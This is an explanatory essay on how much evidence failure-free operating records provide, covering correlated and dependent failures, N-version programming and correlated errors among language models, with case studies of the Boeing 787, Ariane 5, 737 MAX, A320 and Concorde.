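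Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related observations is worth. Score each trial 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let $v$ be the variance of one score and $c$ the correlation between the scores of any two trials. The average of $n$ scores then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[nv + n(n-1)cv\right] = \frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)c\right].$$

The average of $m$ independent scores would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would pin down the average equally well:

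$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

If $c$ is zero, $m$ equals $n$. If $c$ is positive, $m$ approaches $1/c$ as $n$ grows and never exceeds it.

The formula applies to hardware too. Suppose the thousand pumps have bearings from five batches of 200, and any two bearings from the same batch have a correlation of 0.05. Each batch then counts as about 18 independent bearings, and the thousand bearings count as about 91.

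For the regulator, trials of one design are correlated because a failure suggests that the design is bad. Suppose that failure probabilities across designs follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. (Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, and the mean of Beta($a$, $b$) is $a/(a+b)$.) The average failure probability is 1 in 100, but designs vary widely: about half fail less than once in 10,000 trials, and about one in 40 fails more than once in 10 trials.

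If the regulator picks a design at random and tries it once, it has a 1% chance of failing. If it does fail, the chance that it fails again on the next trial is 10%, because it is now much more likely to be one of the bad designs. Write $P$ for the failure probability of a randomly chosen design and $\mu$ for its mean. Two trials of the same design have a covariance equal to the variance of $P$, so their correlation is

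$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{1}{a+b+1} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

Ten trials of one design therefore count as 5.5 independent trials, a hundred count as 10, and a billion count as 11. Eleven independent trials without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the average failure probability is below about 24%. Ten trials on each of 100 designs, a thousand in all, would count as 550 independent trials.

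The formula compares the precision of averages, so the figure of 11 doesn't suit every purpose. Calculating how often this population of designs would produce a perfect record is a more direct check. A randomly chosen design has about a 16% chance of getting through a billion trials without a failure, even though the average failure probability is 1 in 100. One perfect record is therefore weak evidence that designs of this kind are generally safe. It is strong evidence about the particular design that achieved it, because it lowers that design's expected failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

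The ceiling is so low because a few designs in this population are very bad. If no design failed more than once in a million trials, $c$ could be at most one in a million, and a single fleet could count for a million trials or more. But the fleet's own record can't establish that, because the correlation depends on how much designs differ, and estimating it requires data from several designs.

### When one run depends on the last

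Even for the owner, each run counts in full only if the runs are independent. Inputs often change gradually, so once they enter a range that the program handles wrongly, they may stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory and make the next failure more likely. Salako and Zhao add the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes several mistakes in a row.

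To measure the effect on confidence, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model that Klotz introduced in 1973. It has two parameters: $x$ is the probability that any given run fails, and $\lambda$ is the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the runs are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures come in bursts. The overall failure probability has to stay at $x$, so longer bursts must start less often, and a failure follows a success with probability $(1-\lambda)x/(1-x)$. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is then

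$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

A program that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure if the runs are independent. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, the bursts start a tenth as often as independent failures would, and the chance of no failures rises to 74%. The 30,000 runs then provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. If $\lambda$ is 1, the program fails either on every run or on none, so its chance of no failures is 9,999 in 10,000 however many runs there are.

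An assessor rarely knows $\lambda$, but can say how likely positive dependence is, meaning that $\lambda$ is greater than $x$. Salako and Zhao add this probability to conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. Recall the assessor who was 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, when the requirement was once in 10,000. Suppose this assessor also gives positive dependence a probability of 10%. The worst case puts the whole 10% on a program that barely misses the requirement and has $\lambda = 1$. After $n$ clean demands, the confidence that the program meets the requirement is

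$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.15\,(1-10^{-4})^n + 0.10\,(1-10^{-4})}.$$

| Clean demands | Confidence if surely independent | Confidence with 10% on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 81% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 84% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

Confidence rises at first because the clean record is evidence against ordinary bad programs. It falls later because a clean record that long is unlikely even for the good program. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of handling a million without a failure, while the all-or-nothing program still has a chance of 9,999 in 10,000.

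This also happens to assessors with complete priors. Salako and Zhao considered three, who began between 60% and 83% confident that the program met the requirement and gave positive dependence a probability of 5%. In each case, confidence at first stayed close to the figure for independent runs, then peaked and fell towards zero. They prove that under a continuous prior, the worst-case confidence always eventually falls towards zero if the assessor gives positive dependence any probability above zero. Negative dependence, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when the record is clean.

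The assessor has lost confidence in a claim about the failure probability, but this does not mean that the assessor expects the next run to fail. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, a program that has succeeded once will never fail, so the pessimistic explanation that remains also implies no future failures. Salako and Zhao suggest that the probability of future failure-free operation may be a better measure when failure probabilities change over time.

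The danger is more realistic when $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. With $\lambda = 0.99999$ and the same overall failure probability of 1 in 10,000, bursts last 100,000 runs on average and start about once in a billion runs. The program has a 99.9% chance of completing a million runs without a failure, but it might later fail 100,000 times in a row.

The model links each run only to the one before, so it can't represent failures that recur with the seasons or faults that a software update introduces. It also describes a single sequence of runs, while the copies in a fleet run at the same time. For the 29 February fault, the copies fail together because they all have the same date, so a fleet's runs on any one day are close to the all-or-nothing case.

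### A ceiling on confidence

The eventual decline disappears if the program might have no faults at all, because a clean record never counts against a perfect program. In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free. Suppose the assessor also gives positive dependence a probability of 10%. The remaining 20% belongs to programs that have faults and fail independently, and a long enough clean record rules these out. That leaves the fault-free program and the all-or-nothing one:

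$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + (1-10^{-4}) \times 0.1} \approx 87.5\%$$

The assessor's confidence reaches 80% after 10,000 demands and 86% after 30,000, but it never exceeds 87.5%, however long the clean record. To raise that limit, the assessor needs some other reason to doubt that the runs are dependent, such as a check that the demands included difficult ones. If that lowered the 10% to 1%, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

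A few failures can help an assessor who doesn't expect perfection. A single failure among many successes rules out an all-or-nothing program, which can't produce a mixture of the two. With enough further successes, confidence can then approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of runs needed. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor began at least as confident in positive dependence as in the developers' goal, worst-case confidence is zero and stays there.

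### Programs that different people write

A regulator can learn more about how safe a kind of program is by looking at more programs of that kind. Engineers have also run several separately written programs at once and taken a majority vote, a safety technique called N-version programming. Whether the programs fail independently matters in both cases.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program examined simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results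 with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently, a tenth of the actual number.

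About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero at the chosen point but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

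The students' backgrounds don't explain the overlap. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. However, the experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

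Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why joint failures should be common. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on the input $x$. Two programs by independently chosen programmers both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

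If two program versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be $(E[\theta])^2$, where $\theta$ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every input is equally hard, and that is rarely true of a real problem. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

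The effect can be far larger for programs. In one of their examples, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, each of the hardest inputs causes one program in ten to fail, and the average program fails on one input in 5,000. By the formula above, two programs then fail together on about one input in 170,000, compared with one in 25 million if they failed independently. A majority vote would need five independent programs to fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but it needs 17 programs like those in the example.

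The algebra is the same as for the regulator's problem, with programs and inputs swapped. Failures of different designs are correlated when inputs differ in difficulty, just as repeated trials of one design are correlated when designs differ in quality. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, pointed out this symmetry and showed that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under another, two programs, one from each method, could even fail together less often than if they failed independently.

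### Shared errors across language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

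Most of the failing programs contained the same mistake. Two of the specification's conditions call for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using a different programming language gave little protection. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

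Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. But at least one group in twenty still failed 419 times, and the single program at the same point in the ranking failed 429 times, so voting barely helped those groups.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

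Other studies examine errors in answers instead of code. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten models that judged chatbot answers, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers three that made forecasts on 568 questions. The last two columns below apply the formula for effective sample size.

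| Source | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that level, three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

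A vote among models with shared errors can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

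Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that errors were more strongly correlated between models that were more accurate, and between those that shared a developer or base architecture.

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation probably applies here too, even though Kohli found that an item's difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the item, whereas in Eckhardt and Lee's model an input is hard if many of the programs fail on it. Some questions may be easy for people but hard for every model trained on much the same text.

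These studies measure ordinary mistakes, and none of them shows how often two models share a rare and dangerous fault. But they are a reason for caution about concluding that models of this kind are safe when ten AI companies each report a clean record. As evidence about models of this kind, the ten records count as at most ten observations, and fewer if the companies use similar data and methods. All ten records would be clean even if the models had a dangerous fault, as long as no user had yet produced the condition that triggers it.

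### Multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each answer from a language model as an independent trial. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts on safety and security risks, 100 times each, at temperature zero, the least random setting. Broadwater then multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict the number of failures in service.

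For 100,000 queries, this gives 1,262 harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 5,361 from Google's smaller Gemma 3N E4B. If failures also include incoherent answers and answers to requests the model should have refused, the totals rise to 7,821 and 19,504.

Broadwater describes this calculation as a first approximation that assumes independent queries and leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on independence, because expected values add up even when events are correlated. But independence does affect how far the actual number is likely to be from the expected one. If the queries are independent, the 1,262 harmful answers have a standard deviation of about 35. If every pair of queries had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 1,100, and it would not be surprising to see a batch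 with almost no harmful answers or one with 3,000. Such correlation could arise, for example, if somebody published a phrase that defeats the model's safeguards and thousands of people tried it in the same week.

Correlation also reduces the evidence the test provides. Each model gave 9,000 answers, but to only 90 prompts. If a model passed all 100 repeats or failed all 100 repeats of each prompt, the 9,000 answers would count as only 90 observations when estimating the failure rate on other prompts of the same kind. Broadwater allows for this when comparing temperatures by resampling prompts instead of answers to calculate confidence intervals. The query volume in the formula must count only requests like the 90 prompts, which are much riskier than ordinary requests.

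Independence matters most for severe failures. Suppose a model is expected to cause 100 severe failures a year. If they occur independently, the chance of a year without any is $e^{-100}$, so a single clean year would be nearly conclusive evidence that the estimate is wrong. If they all come from one shared trigger that has a 1% chance of arising in any year and would cause 10,000 failures at once, the expected number is still 100 a year, but the chance of a clean year is 99%.

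## Whether past use covers the conditions of future use

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a design contains a certain fault. Its trigger condition arises once in 10 billion uses and causes a failure every time. If the fault exists, a billion uses have a 90.5% chance ($e^{-0.1}$) of missing the condition. After a billion uses without a failure, the chance that the fault exists is therefore

$$\frac{0.10 \times e^{-0.1}}{0.10 \times e^{-0.1} + 0.90} \approx 9.1\%.$$

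A billion uses without a failure have lowered the chance by less than one percentage point. The table compares this fault with one whose trigger condition arises a hundred times as often.

| Clean uses | Chance the fault exists, if its trigger arises once in 10 billion uses | Chance the fault exists, if its trigger arises once in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 100 million | 9.9% | 3.9% |
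| 1 billion | 9.1% | under 0.001% |
| 10 billion | 3.9% | practically zero |
| 30 billion | 0.6% | practically zero |

Both columns hold only if the condition had its normal chance of arising during the recorded use. If something about that use prevented the condition from arising, the record would have been clean with or without the fault, and the chance that the fault is present stays at 10% after any number of uses.

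An assessor usually doesn't know which of these situations applies. Suppose that, if the fault exists, there is an even chance that the recorded use excludes its trigger condition. However long the clean record gets, the chance that the fault exists never falls below

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.90} \approx 5.3\%.$$

To get below that, the assessor has to find out what the recorded use included.

The remaining 9.1% matters less if future use resembles past use. The condition then has about a 1 in 10 chance of arising in the next billion uses, so the chance of a failure is about 0.9%. But if the design moves to a setting where the condition arises once in a million uses, it is almost certain to arise within a billion uses, and the chance of a failure is the full 9.1%.

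Nobody knows the trigger condition of an undiscovered fault. After some failures, however, investigators have identified the condition precisely enough to check whether it had occurred in earlier use.

### The Boeing 787's generator counter

In 2015, when the 787 had been carrying passengers for about three and a half years, Boeing told the FAA about a fault it had found in laboratory testing. According to the FAA's order in the Federal Register (2015), each of the aircraft's four main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. (The figure fits a counter that goes up a hundred times a second and can hold about 2.1 billion.) If all four units started at the same time, they all enter that mode together, and the aircraft loses all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned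 that this could lead to loss of control.

If a thousand such aircraft had each been powered continuously for 200 days, they would together have 4.8 million hours without this failure, and the $3/T$ formula would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.6 per million hours. But all thousand would lose power on day 249 if they were left on.

The formula goes wrong because it adds up hours across aircraft, while this fault depends on how long a single aircraft has run without a power-off. A thousand aircraft on day 200 have tested the counter only up to day 200. The relevant figure is the number of aircraft that have reached day 249, which is zero. A single control unit left running in a laboratory for 249 days would reveal the fault with certainty, in about 6,000 hours, or roughly one eight-hundredth of the fleet's total.

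The fleet's record is still good evidence about aircraft whose mechanics switch the power off at least every 200 days, since all of its hours come from within that limit. The FAA set a similar limit when it ordered owners to switch off the power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 per aircraft each time. This left the fault in every control unit but prevented the condition that triggers it. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the rule with a requirement to install new software.

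An engineer can find an overflow like the one at 248 days without knowing the figure in advance, by listing every counter in the program, working out when each will overflow, and comparing those times with the longest run on record. This covers only the conditions somebody thinks to list, but it costs far less than another million hours of flying.

### Ariane 5 and software from another rocket

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Its guidance units, which measure the rocket's position and movement, ran practically the same software as those on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 4 rockets with the same type of unit had never had this failure.

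The fault was in a function that aligns the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

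During those 40 seconds, the function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in that time to exceed the limit, but Ariane 5 gained speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number became too large and the backup guidance unit shut down. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed the same way about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data that the main computer interpreted as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

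The Ariane 4 record was sound evidence about Ariane 4, but it provided no evidence about this fault on Ariane 5, and ten thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have changed that. The record also included little operating time in the air, because the function ran for only about 40 seconds per flight. Even a hundred flights would have given just over an hour.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

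The developers had also planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of a complete flight, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they argued that the units should count as already qualified. The board accepted their arguments as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the explosion, engineers ran the software in a simulation with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

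The board also traced the shutdown to the assumption that any failure would be random. The specification required a guidance unit to stop its processor after any error, which makes sense if the error comes from a broken part and a healthy backup is ready to take over. But both units had a design fault, so both processors stopped even though neither computer was physically damaged. The project had considered software correct until shown to be at fault, and the board recommended assuming the opposite until good methods have shown the software to be correct.

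Ehrenberger's formula, described earlier, reweights a program's record for a new customer who will use some paths through the code more than past customers did. If no past run took a path, the record sets no upper limit on that path's failure probability, which could be 100%. If the new customer will use that path 1% of the time, the upper limit on the overall failure probability can't fall below 1%, however many clean runs there are on the other paths. The same problem arises when an AI model that has completed a billion harmless conversations receives permission to make payments. If 1% of its new tasks involve payments, the record alone can't show that fewer than 1 in 100 of its tasks will go wrong.

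### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX was activated by a false reading from one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. Unlike an overflow at a fixed time, this could have happened on any flight. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control software involved in both crashes, relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots pulled it back up. Each sensor failure affected only one aircraft, but every 737 MAX would have responded to it in the same way.

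The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, and Boeing had delivered a little over 200 by October 2018. If an average of 100 of them flew ten hours a day over those 17 months, the fleet had flown about half a million hours without a fatal accident. That would put the fatal accident rate below 6 per million hours at 95% confidence. The FAA's target for a catastrophic failure is about one per billion hours, which is 6,000 times lower than the rate this record could demonstrate.

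On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On the aircraft's previous flight, a sensor had also given a false reading and MCAS had pushed the nose down. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, regained control and landed at its destination.

According to FlightGlobal, the FAA ordered airlines on November 7 to tell crews how to respond, and on December 3 it completed a forecast of 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing didn't correct the software. FlightGlobal describes 15 as the maximum, while Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) describes it as the minimum. Gizmodo puts the fleet's life at 30 to 45 years and the forecast death toll at 2,920.9. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another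 false sensor reading, bringing the actual death toll to 346.

The forecast of 15 crashes implied that a second crash so soon was very unlikely, even though the total looks alarming. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies ten hours a day for 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 35 million flight hours. The fleet flew perhaps 400,000 hours between the two crashes, so the forecast implied about a 1% chance of another crash in that time.

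The operating record alone implied something much worse. After one failure in $t_0$ hours, the flat prior gives a chance of

$$\left(\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}\right)^2$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. With $t_0$ at 500,000 and $t$ at 400,000, the chance of no further crash is 31%, and the chance of at least one is 69%. This is probably too pessimistic, since the flat prior ignores everything known about airliners in general. It also assumes that the FAA's order changed nothing.

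The forecast's main weakness was its assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the FAA's order and react correctly within ten seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). If the FAA simply multiplied the number of false activations by the share of crews it expected to fail, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 activations, or one per 350,000 flight hours.

That frequency fits what happened. In roughly 900,000 hours, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two aircraft, and the expected number at this rate is between two and three. But the false readings affected three flights, and two of those crashed, whereas the FAA's assumption implied one crash in a hundred such flights. The numbers are tiny and the reconstruction is rough, but if the success rate were 99%, the probability of two crashes in three flights would be about 1 in 3,000.

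Airlines had used similar sensors for decades, so operating records could support an estimate of how often sensors fail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and no crew had yet faced a false activation after reading the FAA's instructions. The assumption that 99% of crews would respond in time was therefore a judgment, not an estimate from operating records.

FAA Administrator Steve Dickson later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft immediately. According to Aerospace America, the FAA had relied on its emergency order to crews. The House Transportation Committee's final report discusses the forecast under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

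### The Airbus A320 and a bit flipped by radiation

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and recovered within about five seconds, and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a copy of the official American record, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board.

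Airlines had flown the A320 family since 1988, and about 9,900 were in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). The JetBlue aircraft was 20 years old, but one of its flight-control computers, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), was running the newest software, L104. Most of the type's operating record therefore came from flights with other software.

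Airbus' *ATA 27* (2025), an alert sent to airlines on November 28, identified a weakness that appears when one model of flight-control computer runs the L104 software and is exposed to solar flares. Earlier software on the same model didn't have the weakness, and neither did any software on a newer model. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus told airlines to reinstall the previous software before the next flight, which took about three hours. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, and around 1,000 of them also needed different hardware.

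The old software was safer in this respect, although L104 was meant to improve safety. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update to protect against loss of control in flight.

The cause is still uncertain. EASA's *ATA 27* (2026), the European aviation regulator's order now in force, calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Most likely, a high-energy particle struck the computer and flipped a bit in its memory. Airbus reached this conclusion by testing other explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling them out, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account from SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre.

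The particle's origin is less clear. Airbus (2025) referred to "intense solar radiation", and ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025) states that solar radiation was elevated at the time. SIDC reports that no solar particle storm was in progress in late October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. SIDC is the better source on this point because it monitors the Sun, while ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, was mainly passing on Airbus's warning. BEA, the French investigation agency, adds another possible factor in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, which says the drop probably occurred while control was switching from one of these computers to the other.

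If cosmic rays are to blame, the trigger was present throughout the A320's history, and the older software tolerated it. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that bits flip quite often at cruising altitude and usually do no harm. Daniels helped to write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data. If radiation corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the other two. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind.

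The older software's long record is evidence that it tolerates flipped bits, because they must have occurred many times across the fleet. That record doesn't apply to L104, which responded differently to the same event. Daniels was surprised that L104 caused an upset so soon after its release.

For this kind of trigger, flight hours can be added up across a fleet, because a particle that hits one aircraft has no effect on the others and each flight hour carries roughly the same chance of a hit. If 6,000 aircraft fly ten hours a day and L104 would cause an upset once in 10 million flight hours, we should expect one across the fleet every five or six months.

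Solar storms complicate this because they expose all the aircraft at once. On November 11, 2025, between the JetBlue incident and the return to the old software, a storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. If the upset rate rises in proportion, a full day at that level equals ten ordinary days of exposure, or about 600,000 flight hours. The chance of an upset that day would have been only about 6%, so it means little that EASA's July 2026 order still describes just one event.

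SIDC notes that the strongest solar radiation storm on record, in 1956, was much larger. A storm that raised radiation a thousandfold for a day would cause about six upsets in the same fleet, each with some chance of breaking up an aircraft. No A320 has flown through a storm like the one in 1956, because the type didn't exist then. A larger fleet wouldn't have added such a storm to the record, because the number of storms in a record depends on how many years it covers.

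An earlier incident shows how specific the conditions for a software failure can be. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found a limitation in the flight-control computers' software, and thought a flipped bit in those computers was extremely unlikely. One of the aircraft's three data units was sending brief false readings of the angle of attack, and the software acted on them only if two came about 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The false readings were rare, and most did not have the timing needed to cause harm.

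### Concorde's accident rate

Before July 2000, Concorde had carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, and people often called it the safest airliner in the world. On July 25, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst, a large piece of it struck the wing, and fuel from a ruptured tank caught fire. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

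A single crash raised Concorde's fatal accident rate from zero to about 11 per million flights, far higher than for other airliners of the time, many of which had rates of about one per million or lower. The change was so large because Concorde had flown very little. Only 14 aircraft ever entered airline service, and together they had made fewer than 90,000 flights. A fleet of 3,000 short-haul airliners, each making six flights a day, would make that many in five days.

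Even before the crash, Concorde's 90,000 flights without an accident supported only the claim that its accident rate was below 33 per million, so it could still have been 30 times as dangerous as its contemporaries. The claim that it was the safest airliner depended on treating zero accidents as an accident rate of zero.

The rate after the crash is almost as uncertain. With one fatal accident in 90,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 62 fatal accidents per million flights. An aircraft with a true rate of one per million would have had a 9% chance of at least one fatal accident in that many flights.

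The crash was more informative than the clean years, though. Suppose someone had thought Concorde's crash rate was equally likely to be 1 or 10 per million flights. The 90,000 clean flights would have raised this person's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 69%. One crash in those 90,000 flights would instead have lowered it from 50% to 18%.

Concorde's record also contained a warning that didn't show up in the count of fatal accidents. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, about one in every 1,500 flights. In six of these, debris had punctured a fuel tank, though none had led to a fire. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods gives a rough estimate of the risk. Someone who began with no idea how often a punctured tank leads to a catastrophe, and then saw six punctures without one, would give the next puncture a 1 in 8 chance of causing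 one. With one puncture in 15,000 flights, this comes to about 8 catastrophes per million flights, close to the rate of 11 per million calculated after the crash.

This estimate may overstate the danger because it treats all punctures alike. A piece of tyre had caused only one of the six, and the airlines had strengthened the wheels and tyres after some serious cases around 1980. But anyone could have made the estimate in 1999 from failures that airlines had already recorded. There was no such warning for the 787's counter or the Ariane software, because neither fault caused smaller failures first.

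Concorde returned to service in November 2001 with linings in its fuel tanks and a new type of tyre, and retired in 2003. It made far too few flights in those two years to show whether the changes worked. The evidence for the changes came mainly from tests in which engineers ran the new tyres over metal strips.

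## Whether a record carries over to a new version

Under IEC's rules, an assessor can combine operating hours only if they come from the identical version, so every new release begins with no record. Applied strictly, this would leave most software with hardly any record. A pump maker that issues a new control program twice a year would lose the fleet's accumulated hours each time, and AI companies replace their leading models more often than that. But a new version is usually the old one with some changes, so it seems wasteful to discard the whole record.

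### Improving a design in small steps

In much of engineering, a long series of small changes is an accepted way to build something safe. If twenty bridges of one type have stood for decades, an engineer can make the next one 5% longer and calculate how much the load on each beam rises. The old bridges are good evidence about the new one because a small change in length causes a small change in load, and the beams have some strength to spare.

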